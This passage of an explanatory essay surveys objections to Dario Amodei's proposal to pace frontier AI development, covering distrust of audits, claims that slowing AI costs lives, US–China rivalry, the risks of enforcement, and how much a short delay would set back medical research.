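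Others find this far too weak. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, supports most of the proposals but suspects that companies could game risk reports and audits without much difficulty. He complains that Amodei does not explain why he believes companies can build such AI safely, and asks whether Amodei would favour a pause that every country joined.

### Reasons not to slow down

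Some opponents of slowing AI point to the lives that faster science could save. The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in his 2023 *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called the resulting deaths a form of murder. His claim holds only if forecasts of rapid medical progress are right and the risk of catastrophe is very small, and he gives little evidence for either.

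Others start from rivalry between countries. President Trump rejected a slowdown because "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*. The Chinese newspaper Global Times described Amodei's proposal as an attempt to hold China back and preserve American dominance. There is some reason for that view, since Amodei wants to keep advanced chips from China while the US slows down (The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*). He also rejects a complete pause, partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first. If each government believes the other will continue, neither will stop, even if both would prefer that everyone did.

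A third group distrusts the people who would enforce the rules. Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of an AI video start-up, objects that Amodei would give officials the power to stop AI without saying who would keep them in check. He also expects that rules only rich companies can afford to follow would protect those companies from competitors. Both he and Amodei have a commercial interest in the outcome. Bostrom, who favours a short pause at the right time, lists similar dangers. Governments could pause too early and lose public support for a later pause, drive the work into secret military projects, or build a surveillance system to enforce the pause. Computers would also keep improving during the pause, so AI might advance abruptly when it ended.

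How much a slowdown in AI development would set back science depends on what limits progress on each problem. If drug companies already have more promising compounds than they can test, a six-week delay to the next model would harm patients little or not at all. If treating a disease requires an idea that only a better model would find, the treatment arrives six weeks later. During the delay, companies could still use existing models to work on malaria or sleeping sickness, if someone paid them to.
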